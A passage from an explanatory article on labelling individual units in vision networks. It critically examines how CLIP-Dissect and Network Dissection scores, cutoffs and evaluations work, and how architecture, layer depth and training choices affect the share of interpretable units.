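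The first few images matter much more than the last, even though the weights look almost equal. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 for some image, which is 20 times an even share among 20,000 words. Compared with a probability of zero, this raises the factor by 50% if the image ranks first (from 0.002 to 0.003), but by 3% if it ranks 100th. When the probabilities are this small, the top ten images have about a third of the total influence.

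An image that does not fit the word can lower the score only by a limited amount, because its factor can't fall below 1 − w(x). If half of a unit's top images show cats and the other half show cars, "cat" still gains about half as much as it would if all of them showed cats. The cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 could therefore receive a fairly high score for either word.

### What averaging leaves out

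Averaging an activation map discards where the unit fired. In a map of 7 by 7 values, a single 49 surrounded by zeros gives the same average as a 1 in every position, so a unit that responds strongly to one small lamp can have the same average as one that responds faintly to the whole room. CLIP also scores the whole image rather than the patch that activated the unit.

As a result, the label may name something that merely accompanies what the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng found several examples in the first layer of a ResNet-152. One unit that probably responds to blue got the label "underwater", and one that probably responds to stripes got "zebra". In the worst case, the label missed that the unit fires on white backgrounds. The method named other colours correctly. It also identified a unit that responds to text, although it had no information about where the text was in the images.

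### Two evaluators and a crowd

To check the labels, two evaluators looked at 50 random units from each of five layers in both networks, 500 units in total. For each unit, they saw the ten images that activated it most strongly and said whether the label matched them. A "yes" counted as 1, a "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. Evaluators could answer "maybe" if the label fitted three to six of the images, or if it fitted most of them but was too general or slightly off.

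The mean score was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng read this as the share of units that the labels describe well, but the true share could be much lower, because 31% "yes" and 69% "maybe" answers would give the same mean. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of units and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4%.

A larger study on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk covered up to 200 units per layer. Three workers per unit rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5.

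| Layer | ResNet-18, evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, evaluators (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Layer 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Layer 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Layer 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Layer 4 (last) | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The scores are lowest in the middle layers. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that units in the first layers correspond to clear, simple concepts and units in the last layers to clear, complex ones, while units in between are harder to describe. A low rating could mean either that a unit has no simple description or that the method picked the wrong word for it.

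The crowd workers gave the labels an average rating of 3.57. They also rated labels drawn at random from the word list, for ten units per layer, and gave these an average of 2.61. A random word should have scored close to 1, so the workers were either careless or generous. The real labels' average was only about 40% of the way from the random labels' average to a perfect 5. The two evaluators did not rate any random labels, so nobody knows how much of their 0.655 reflects the same generosity.

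### The cutoff of 0.16

Oikarinen and Weng counted a unit as interpretable if its label's SoftWPMI score was above a cutoff. They chose the lowest cutoff at which the units above it had an average rating of at least 0.75 from the two evaluators. That cutoff was 0.16, which gave the shares of 69.7% and 77.8%.

The average of 0.75 is therefore a result of how they chose the cutoff, and they did not check it on a new set of rated units. The units at or below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, slightly better than a "maybe" for every label, so the cutoff does not cleanly separate interpretable units from uninterpretable ones.

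With natural logarithms, a score of 0.16 means F(k, t) is 17% higher than the layer's average. That seems a low threshold for the best match among 20,000 words. Oikarinen and Weng don't report how often 100 randomly chosen images would exceed it, so the score has no known chance level, unlike IoU, for which chance is easy to calculate.

The ratings also suggest that the shares are too high. Units above the cutoff averaged 0.75 and those below it averaged 0.53, so an overall mean of 0.655 implies that about 58% of the rated units were above the cutoff. Some difference from the published shares is expected, because the rated sample gave all five layers equal weight, while layer 4 contains about half of their units. But weighting the ratings by layer size gives means of only 0.62 for ResNet-18 and 0.66 for ResNet-50, so better labels in the large layers can't explain shares of 70% and 78%. One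 possible reason for the high shares is that scores run higher in large layers. The highest possible score is the logarithm of the number of units, which is 4.2 for a layer of 64 units and 7.6 for one of 2,048.

### Why the shares are not comparable with 40%

The two methods differ in nearly every choice that affects the share.

| | Network Dissection, AlexNet | CLIP-Dissect, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 |
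|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pixels in the strongest 0.5% of positions | The 100 images with the highest average activation |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 20,000 words |
| Who decides where a concept applies | Mostly people | CLIP |
| Cutoff | IoU above 0.04 | SoftWPMI above 0.16 |
| Penalty for missing other examples of the concept | Yes | None |
| Layers | The last convolutional layer | Not stated, but the ratings cover five |

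The fifth row probably matters most. Every lamp that a unit misses lowers its IoU for "lamp", whereas CLIP-Dissect only requires lamps to be common among the unit's top 100 images. In the image set used for the crowd study, those 100 were fewer than one in a thousand.

The hand counts are a closer comparison, because people also judged whether a phrase fitted the images that activated a unit most strongly. Their shares of 60% and 76% are similar to CLIP-Dissect's 70% and 78%. This agreement is some evidence that CLIP can replace a person in naming a unit's theme, but the hand counts, like CLIP-Dissect, miss any second concept the unit responds to.

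### How the words and images change the labels

Labels are easier to check for output units, because the correct labels are known. Oikarinen and Weng compared the label for each of ResNet-50's 1,000 output units with its class name, using a language model to score their similarity in meaning. Identical phrases score 1.

| Word list | Probing images | Similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | ImageNet | 0.42 |
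| 3,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | ImageNet | 0.53 |
| The 1,000 class names | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 20,000 common words | Broden | 0.39 |
| 20,000 common words | CIFAR-100 | 0.37 |

Network Dissection scored 0.30 with its own images and concepts. As with Broden, the choice of words matters more than their number, since the 1,000 class names gave much better results than the 20,000 common words. The images also matter. When the list contained only the class names, the method picked exactly the right one for 95% of units with ImageNet photographs, 71% with Broden's images and 46% with the very small images in CIFAR-100.

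With probing images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, the method still labelled 46 of 118 dog units with the right breed and 22 of 59 bird units with the right species. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept absent from the probing images has an IoU of zero. The drawback is that a label does not guarantee that any probing image showed the named concept.

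In the fairest direct comparison, both methods used Broden's images and concepts to label 267 output units of the Places365 network whose class names are in Broden. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of these units and Network Dissection for 44%. This supports CLIP-Dissect's choice of labels, but output units are a special case, so the result is only weak evidence of how many hidden units have a single meaning.

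A small change in the set of images can change a hidden unit's label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random samples from Broden, each as large as the original but with some images repeated and others missing. They relabelled the units of a ResNet-50 with each sample. On average, a unit's most common label appeared in 67% of the runs with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with Network Dissection. Yan and colleagues suggest that using information about where a unit fires makes labels more stable. But in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, CLIP-Dissect was the more stable method, with 54% compared with 28% for Network Dissection. The share of units that pass a cutoff can stay the same even when their labels change, because a unit can pass in every run with a different label each time.

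### Testing labels with generated images

Later studies of such labels mostly report average scores instead of a share of interpretable units. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a label by giving it to an image generator. If the label is "lamp", the generator makes pictures of lamps, and the AUC measures how well the unit's activation separates them from ordinary photographs. For output units, the correct class names scored 0.98 or 0.99, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, about the level of guessing.

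Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, repeated the test on a different sample of units and added their own method. LINE starts with ImageNet class names, has a language model suggest better labels over ten rounds, and tests each suggestion on generated pictures. The table shows each method's AUC for the last hidden layer, including that of INVERT, which Bykov and colleagues built around AUC.

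| Network | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

A unit can score this high and still have several meanings. Pictures of cats would strongly activate the cat-and-car unit, so "cat" would get an AUC close to 1. The test doesn't measure what else the unit responds to. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images generally have this weakness and tend to favour labels that are too narrow. The other score in CoSy, the difference in average activation, has the same problem. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels at random, this score fell for only 60% of units.

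In LINE, the language model suggested a better label than any on the fixed list for 25% of units on average, and for up to 44% in some networks. One unit's first labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and its final label was "weightlifting". "Pool table" was also suspiciously common among the Broden labels, and this unit suggests that the lack of a better label could be one reason. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that the search may find only one of a polysemantic unit's meanings.

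### Testing labels on all images

A stricter test is whether the label predicts a unit's activation, strong or weak, on any image. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) used a model similar to CLIP to estimate how likely each label was to apply to each of thousands of images. They then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations, so a perfect label would score 1.

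| Last hidden layer | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of variation it accounts for. CLIP-Dissect's labels account for about 4% of the variation in activation in ResNet-50 and 5% in ResNet-18, though it counts 78% and 70% of units in those networks as interpretable. The low figures are partly due to CLIP-Dissect's design, since its 100 top images account for only about 1.5% of a unit's effect on ResNet-50's predictions. Errors in the model that evaluates the images may also contribute.

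People do not find much closer agreement between labels and units. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers marked which images showed the labelled concept, and the images came from the unit's whole range of activation. For 100 units of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels had an average correlation of 0.15 with the activations, or 0.18 when a model's estimates helped to correct the workers' mistakes. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a concept present in 10 of 1,000 images, a single worker would wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990. Such mistakes lower the scores. The study used statistical corrections to limit this effect, but the true correlations may be somewhat higher.

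The linear explanations in the table do better because they describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "2 × dog + 1 × pet", and fit the weights to all its activations. They use an average of 4.7 concepts per unit in ResNet-50 and 4.3 in ResNet-18. As with compositional formulas, the number of concepts is not the number of meanings a unit has, because the search adds any concept that improves the correlation by at least 0.02, even if it is closely related to those already included. For example, Oikarinen and Weng consider one ResNet-50 unit to have mostly a single meaning, but it responds to different types of birds at different strengths, which may take several terms to describe.

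The choice of words also affects the result here, but a longer list is not always better. For ResNet-50, a mixed list of 8,438 terms (class names, Broden concepts and common nouns) gave a correlation of 0.38, while the 20,000 common words gave 0.36 and the class names alone gave 0.34. The longest list probably did worse than the mixed one because it lacks some of the precise names that ImageNet uses and includes many words that don't help describe a picture.

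## Do some architectures and layers have more matched units?

CLIP-Dissect's high shares for ResNets don't establish whether ResNets have more matched units than AlexNet, because the shares for the two networks were measured with different methods. Bau and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2017, which Zhou and colleagues later extended. They ran Network Dissection on the last convolutional layer of several architectures, using the same images and cutoff. However, they ranked the architectures by the number of unique concepts, which favours layers with more units.

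### The ranking and its reversal

ResNet had the most unique concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. But when Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique concepts by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first.

The widest of these layers has more than eight times as many units as the narrowest. AlexNet's later snapshot has 61 concepts for 256 units, a ratio of 24%. The last column shows how many concepts each of the other networks would need to equal that ratio.

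| Network | Place by unique concepts | Units in the last convolutional layer | Concepts needed for a ratio of 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 2,048 | 488 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 2,208 | 526 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 512 | 122 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 1,024 | 244 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 256 | 61 |

Freiesleben observes that ResNet's units match about a quarter of Broden's concepts, which implies roughly 300 concepts, or a ratio of 15%. ResNet can therefore match almost five times as many concepts as AlexNet and still have a lower ratio. The length of the concept list also limits the ratio for wide layers. Because the list has 1,197 concepts, ResNet-152's ratio could not exceed 58% even if every unit matched a concept.

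Zhou and colleagues warn that the number of unique concepts might favour large networks. The ratio of unique concepts to units is only a lower limit for the matched share, because several units can match the same concept. With 300 concepts, ResNet-152's share could be anywhere from 15% to 100%. Neither paper states in its text how many units matched in each design, so VGG's first place doesn't show that it has the largest matched share.

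The ranking only loosely supports Bau and colleagues' suggestion that deeper networks are more interpretable. GoogLeNet matches fewer concepts than VGG-16, even though it has 22 layers to VGG-16's 16 and twice as many units in its last layer. DenseNet-161 ranks second to ResNet-152 despite being deeper and wider. The designs also differ in how their layers connect and how finely their activation maps divide the image, so five networks are too few to isolate the effect of depth.

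Comparing only the last layers may also be unfair to GoogLeNet. On their project page, Bau and colleagues show the two best units for each of five objects in three networks trained on Places365. The table gives the IoU of the better unit in each pair.

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
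| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Airplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

GoogLeNet beats VGG-16 on four of the five objects, although it ranks lower by unique concepts. Four of its five best units are in an earlier layer, whose maps are 14 by 14, compared with 7 by 7 in its last layer. The last layer may have missed some matches because its maps are coarser. But the objects were hand-picked, and a network with more units has more chances of having one very good unit for each object, so the table is weak evidence about typical units.

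Among the objects that ResNet-152's units match, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of units matching an object and those units' average IoU.

### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues also tested width in AlexNet by expanding its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. They replaced the fully connected layers that normally follow it with an average of each unit's activation map, connected directly to the output. After training on Places365, this network was about half a percentage point less accurate than the standard AlexNet, but it had many more matched units and unique concepts.

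Zhou and colleagues then tripled the width of the second, third and fourth convolutional layers too. Accuracy was about half a percentage point higher than the standard network's, and the number of unique concepts rose throughout the convolutional layers. Some of these gains may have come from removing the fully connected layers rather than from the added width.

The number of unique concepts did not rise significantly further with 1,024 or 2,048 units in the last layer. If the number of concepts stays the same while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio of concepts to units falls by more than 60%.

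The matched share need not fall with it. Suppose each unit has a 40% chance of matching something and is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts. The expected number of unique concepts among *N* units is then

100 × (1 − 0.996^N)

The stock of 100 concepts is invented, but it reproduces the 64 concepts in AlexNet's earlier snapshot.

| Units | Matched units | Unique concepts | Ratio of concepts to units | Matched share |
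|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 25% | 40% |
| 512 | 205 | 87 | 17% | 40% |
| 768 | 307 | 95 | 12% | 40% |
| 1,024 | 410 | 98 | 10% | 40% |
| 2,048 | 819 | 100 | 5% | 40% |

Real concepts are not equally common, so a real count would level off more gradually. Still, a layer with a ratio of 5% can have the same matched share as one with 25%. By the same reasoning, doubling the width should have lowered VGG's ratio compared with AlexNet's. It was higher, so something other than width must have helped.

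Bau and colleagues give two possible reasons why the count stopped growing. AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or more concepts may not help it classify scenes. ResNet-152 could help decide between them, because it was trained on the same task and its last layer has 2,048 units, as many as the widest AlexNet's. If ResNet-152 matches many more concepts, the task cannot be what limits AlexNet.

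Broden's labels may also be too coarse to show some of the growth. If a wider layer has separate units for different types of lamp, they still count as one concept.

### From the first layer to the last

Units in AlexNet's first layer take input from only 11 by 11 pixels, while those in later layers use more of the image. The hand labels that Zhou and colleagues report for the network trained on 205 kinds of scene show that what units respond to also changes from layer to layer. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the interpretable units, and the few others in that group respond to materials.

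| Layer | Interpretable units | Colours and textures | Objects, parts and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 (96%) | 2 (4%) |
| Conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 (78%) | 26 (21%) |
| Conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 (44%) | 137 (55%) |
| Conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 (35%) | 158 (61%) |
| Conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 (18%) | 151 (78%) |

Network Dissection shows the same shift from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Zhou and colleagues found more object and scene units in the later layers of every architecture they examined.

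The evidence is less clear on whether later layers have more interpretable units. The hand-labelled share dips in the second layer before rising to 76%, but in the 2014 hand count, the share was about 60% in every layer. People rated CLIP-Dissect's labels lowest in the middle layers of two ResNets.

The automatic counts rise more steeply. The table compares the third and fifth layers of AlexNet, using figures from MIT CSAIL's result pages. "Hybrid" is a version trained on both ImageNet and Places.

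| Layer and training | Units | Matched units | Unique concepts | Matched share | Matched units per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3, Places, 0.3 million steps | 384 | 101 | 38 | 26% | 2.7 |
| Conv3, Hybrid | 384 | 110 | 40 | 29% | 2.8 |
| Conv5, Places, 1.2 million steps | 256 | 102 | 64 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Conv5, Places, 2.4 million steps | 256 | 99 | 61 | 39% | 1.6 |

All four layers have about 100 matched units. The matched share is lower in conv3 because that layer is wider, and the number of distinct concepts is lower because more units match the same concept. In the conv3 trained on Places, nine units match grass and seven match trees. In the Hybrid version, seven match grass, seven match sky and four match skyscrapers.

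Between conv3 and conv5, the matched share rises by about half, but the share that people could interpret rises by less than a fifth. Some of the rise in the matched share therefore probably comes from Broden's bias towards late layers. Raters accepted only 54% of Network Dissection's labels for interpretable units in conv3, compared with 71% in conv5. The conv3 snapshot also had less training, which could explain some of the difference.

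The 2020 study of VGG-16 compares two layers of equal width. Conv5_1 and conv5_3 each have 512 units and maps of 14 by 14 values, so neither has an advantage in size or resolution. Bau and colleagues counted these concepts:

| Category | Conv5_1 | Conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 70 | 93 |

The total number of concepts rises by 23, with 23 more objects, three more materials and three fewer parts. Parts peak in conv5_1 and objects in the last layer, as one would expect if the network assembles objects from their parts. These are again counts of concepts, not of units, and the 2020 list has no textures, which lowers the counts for earlier layers more than for later ones.

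The same study also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens, and found the most object and part concepts in a middle layer rather than the last. The network turns random numbers into pixels, so its layers run in roughly the opposite direction to a classifier's. Bau and colleagues list 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in that middle layer. If these are all its matched units, they make up 13% of the layer's 512. This share is not directly comparable with a classifier's because the masks came from generated pictures.

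### Vision transformers

Network Dissection was built for a kind of convolutional unit that vision transformers don't have. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of blocks. In each block, a step called attention updates each patch's list with information from all the others, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each list separately. Researchers can treat each position in the MLP's output as a neuron and label it as they would a convolutional unit.

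*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in four transformers, each with 12 blocks and 768 output neurons per block. It used 20,000 common words as candidate labels and 113,305 probing images from ImageNet and Broden. It also labelled a ResNet-50 for comparison.

The concepts matched by the transformers' neurons changed with depth much as they do in convolutional networks, even though attention covers the whole image from the first block and early neurons could in principle respond to whole objects. Colours were the main category in the first block and almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants were dominant. Early neurons also responded most strongly to visually simpler images.

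Early layers had fewer than 100 unique concepts and late layers about twice as many. In the first layer of the transformer trained on class labels, 19 neurons were labeled "green", whereas in later layers a concept usually appeared only once or twice. Concepts also repeat less in AlexNet's conv5 than in its conv3, although the two studies used different methods.

The share of labelled neurons barely varied between the networks. The figures for transformers are averages per layer, and the ResNet-50 row combines five layers.

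| Network | What it learned from | Neurons or units | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Images with class labels | 768 | 317 | 41% |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 768 | 323 | 42% |
| CLIP | Images with text | 768 | 309 | 40% |
| MAE | Images with parts hidden, which it had to fill in | 768 | 331 | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | Images with class labels | 3,904 | 1,649 | 42% |

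The similarity between these shares and AlexNet's 40% is a coincidence. Dorszewski and colleagues counted a neuron as labelled if its score was above the average for its layer. If every score in a layer doubled, the average would double too, and the same neurons would pass. The share therefore depends on how the scores spread around their average, not on how high they are, so a layer of poorly matched neurons could easily reach 40% as well. They chose this cutoff to leave a similar number of neurons in each layer, so that they could compare the layers' concepts fairly, and it does this well.

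Oikarinen and Weng counted 78% of ResNet-50's units as interpretable using a fixed cutoff of 0.16, compared with 42% here. Both studies applied CLIP-Dissect to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so most of the gap probably comes from the cutoff.

The average scores, which are more informative than the shares, were 0.17 for three of the transformers and 0.21 for DINOv2. In the supervised transformer, the average hardly changed from layer to layer, so neurons in its early layers fitted their labels about as well as those in its late layers. ResNet-50 also averaged 0.21, but its layers differ in width, and the highest possible score rises with the number of units in a layer.

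These numbers cannot extend the 2017 ranking to transformers, because CLIP-Dissect does not measure how well a neuron outlines a concept. An IoU could be calculated, since each neuron has one value per patch and these values form a map. But a high value at one patch may reflect information that attention brought in from elsewhere in the image, so a neuron that responds to lamps could have a low IoU because its high values are not where the lamp is.

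## How does training change the share?

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different matched shares if they were trained differently. Zhou and colleagues studied this by varying the images, task and settings used to train AlexNet. They report most results as numbers of unique concepts, so the shares below come from the unit lists on the project's result pages.

### The starting point

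Before training, a network's weights are random, so any match between a unit and a concept is a coincidence. An AlexNet trained on Places for only nine steps is close to this untrained state. At 256 images per step, it had learned from about 2,300 of its 2.4 million photographs. MIT CSAIL lists 55 of the 384 units (14%) in the network's third layer, conv3, as matched, covering ten concepts. At least 11 of these units match "chequered", with scores of up to 0.08, and four match "sky", with scores of up to 0.09.

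A filter with random weights can score higher than a randomly scattered mask, which reaches at most about an eighth of the cutoff, because the filter usually reacts more to strong contrast than to a blank wall. A chequerboard is almost all contrast. Each of Broden's 47 textures covers about 2% of the pixels in the texture photographs. If a unit is on at 2% of those pixels, it reaches the IoU cutoff of 0.04 for "chequered" when about 8% of its mask lies on chequered patterns. That is a little under four times the random level, and a general sensitivity to contrast could easily produce it.

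MIT CSAIL lists 101 matched units in conv3 after a full training run, so the layer had more than half that number almost from the start. But training changes which units match. For example, the one unit that matched grass after nine steps is not among the nine that match grass in the trained layer. The early count therefore doesn't show that half of the trained layer's matches are coincidences.

### How matches develop

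The table shows two layers of this network during training. The standard run ended at about 300,000 steps, but the researchers continued training well beyond that.

| Layer | Training steps | Passes through the training images | Matched units | Matched share | Unique concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv3 | 9 | 0.001 | 55 of 384 | 14% | 10 |
| Conv3 | 27,396 | 3 | 76 of 384 | 20% | 30 |
| Conv3 | 300,818 | 32 | 101 of 384 | 26% | 38 |
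| Conv5 | 12,164 | 1.3 | 88 of 256 | 34% | 29 |
| Conv5 | 1,200,818 | 128 | 102 of 256 | 40% | 64 |
| Conv5 | 2,400,818 | 256 | 99 of 256 | 39% | 61 |

In conv3, as in conv5, the number of distinct concepts grows much faster than the share of matched units. MIT CSAIL found that by 27,396 steps the number of concepts had tripled, while the number of matched units had risen by only 38%. In conv5, doubling the training after 1.2 million steps barely changes either number.

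Conv5's share rose only slightly during training, but many of its units gained or lost a match. Of the ten grass units that MIT CSAIL lists at 12,164 steps, six still match a concept in the last snapshot: five match grass and one matches trees. Only one of the nine sky units still matches a concept, which is now "skyscraper". The other eight score highest on concepts such as "blue", "hair" and "building", but below the cutoff. So 12 of these 19 units had lost their match by the end of training. Since the total rose from 88 to 99, at least 23 other units must have gained one.

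The 12 units may have become harder to interpret, but they may also have become more specialised. A unit that once fired on any patch of sky might now fire only on rooftops against the sky, a concept Broden has no label for. Its IoU would fall even though it responded to a more specific concept.

Zhou and colleagues report that object and part units begin to emerge at about 10,000 steps, a little more than one pass through the training images. They are probably referring to units for things with a definite shape, because Broden also counts sky and grass as objects, and some units match those after nine steps. Some units settle before step 10,000. Unit 138 in conv5, for example, already responds to snowy mountains at step 2,446.

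Other units change their concept during training. Unit 74, the best-matched unit in the late snapshots, first matched roads and later cars. Unit 108 went from roads to airplanes. Cars and airplanes both stand on tarmac, so these units may have learned to detect the surface before the vehicle. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe such changes as a move from visually simple concepts to more complex ones. But Zhou and colleagues found no general progression from one category to another, such as conv5 units changing from texture units to object units.

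### Places and ImageNet

The training images also matter. Bau and colleagues found the most unique concepts in networks trained on Places365, fewer in those trained on Places205 (the version with 205 kinds of scene) and the fewest in those trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher counts for Places to the objects in scenes. A network that has to recognise kitchens benefits from units for stoves and sinks, even if the training data doesn't label those objects.

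The rival explanation, that Broden's list favours Places networks, probably accounts for only some of the gap. The 2014 hand count, which didn't use Broden, also found more object units in the scene network than in the ImageNet network. Bias in the list also can't easily explain why Places365 comes out ahead of Places205, since both contain the same kind of photograph. Places365 has fewer images (1.6 million, compared with 2.4 million) but more kinds of scene, so a network may need to recognise more objects to tell them apart.

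The ImageNet network's matched share could still be just as high. If it developed ten units for different breeds of dog, all ten would match Broden's "dog" label, adding ten matched units but only one unique concept.

The only available comparison of shares is between the two versions of conv3 that MIT CSAIL lists. Adding ImageNet's object photographs to the Places training data did not lower the share in that layer. However, conv3 is an early layer, and the two networks may have trained for different lengths of time.

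### Switching from one to the other

Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Places, meaning they continued its training on the new images. They also fine-tuned a Places AlexNet on ImageNet, then checked whether each conv5 unit in the two networks still had the same concept. From ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their concept, and in the other direction 135 (53%) did. Between the two late snapshots of the Places network, where the task stayed the same, about 86% did.

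The units that changed usually moved to something that looked similar. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 that changed on the way from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 |
| Similar texture | 31 |
| Similar colours | 18 |
| Similar type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Two dog units became a horse unit and a cow unit, which makes sense because the network now has to recognise pastures and corrals. Unit 15 switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and in between it was labelled "white" and then "crystalline".

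The number of unique object concepts first fell and then rose as the ImageNet network adapted to Places. When the Places network adapted to ImageNet, the number fell slowly, and several units became dog units. The share of units that match a concept could still have held steady, since a unit that switches from "bed" to "dog" matches a concept both before and after.

The fine-tuned networks were almost as accurate as networks trained from scratch and reached their accuracy faster. A fine-tuned network's matched share therefore results from both rounds of training.

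### Learning without labels

Training on ImageNet or Places requires people to label every image. Self-supervised networks instead learn from a task whose answers come with the data, such as restoring the colours of a photograph or putting the pieces of a cut-up image back in order. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks, trained with methods published mostly between 2015 and 2017. All but one used AlexNet's design or a close variant.

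These networks had many texture units and few object units. The table compares three of them with the Places network. Ego-motion is the camera's own movement, and "learning by moving" is a related method.

| What conv5 learned from | Matched units | Matched share | Unique concepts | Object units | Texture and colour units | Scene, part and material units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene labels | 99 | 39% | 61 | 51 | 37 | 11 |
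| Learning by moving | 60 | 23% | 16 | 9 | 51 | 0 |
| Sound | 48 | 19% | 21 | 7 | 37 | 4 |
| Ego-motion | 37 | 14% | 13 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The self-supervised networks have about as many texture and colour units as the network trained on labels, or more. Their shares are lower because they have fewer units in the other categories, especially objects. The few objects they match are mostly simple. Seven of the nine object units in MIT CSAIL's list for learning by moving match sky or grass, and both object units in its list for ego-motion match sky. Matches with sky and textures require very little learning, as the barely trained conv3 has shown.

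Many of the texture units also duplicate one another. At least ten units in the learning-by-moving network match "lined", and nine in the ego-motion network match "veined". Learning by moving therefore covers fewer concepts than learning from sound, even though it produces more matched units.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. The best example is the sound network, which learned to predict a video's background sound from its frames. Recognising people and vehicles should help with that task, and MIT CSAIL's list for this network includes two units for cars, one for highways, two for heads and one for hair.

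Their other example is less convincing. The network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, which they take as a sign that it didn't need them. But it never received colour as input, so its units had no colours to respond to. Even the Places network, which did receive colour, has only one colour unit, largely because Network Dissection makes most colours hard to match.

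Captions are a stronger form of supervision. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO images with five captions each, together with a second network that turned the ResNet's output into a sentence. Many object units emerged in the last convolutional layer. This fits the idea that the task determines the concepts, since captions name the objects in a picture. But the network was a ResNet rather than an AlexNet, so the architecture may also have contributed.

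The low object counts probably reflect the early self-supervised methods more than learning without labels in general. When Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network, the supervised networks did much better, so the self-supervised ones had learned less that was useful for recognising images. Later methods have narrowed this gap. DINOv2, which learned without labels, had the highest average CLIP-Dissect score of the four transformers that Dorszewski and colleagues examined, though this score can't be converted into a matched share.

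### Random restarts and dropout

Training starts from random weights, which could account for some of the differences between networks. To check this, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places205 three more times from new random weights. All three copies classified about 50.0% of scenes correctly and had similar numbers of matched units and unique concepts, so the starting weights are unlikely to explain a large difference between two AlexNets. The copies may still have learned different concepts.

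Zhou and colleagues then removed dropout, which switches off random units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. AlexNet uses it only in the fully connected layers, which come after conv5. Without it, accuracy fell slightly, to 49.2%, and conv5 had more texture units and fewer object units. They don't explain why. Dropout may make the later layers favour units that are informative on their own, and a unit for beds may be more informative about a scene than one for stripes.

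### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation had a much larger effect. This technique puts each unit's activations on a common scale during training. For an activation *x*, it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations over the current batch of images, and the network learns γ and β. With batch normalisation in every convolutional layer, AlexNet's accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, but the number of matches fell sharply.

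Each unit has its own activation threshold, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its mask unchanged. The difference must therefore come from what the units learned rather than from the rescaling itself.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. Suppose one unit responds to lamps with activation *l* and another to beds with activation *b*. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with two mixtures:

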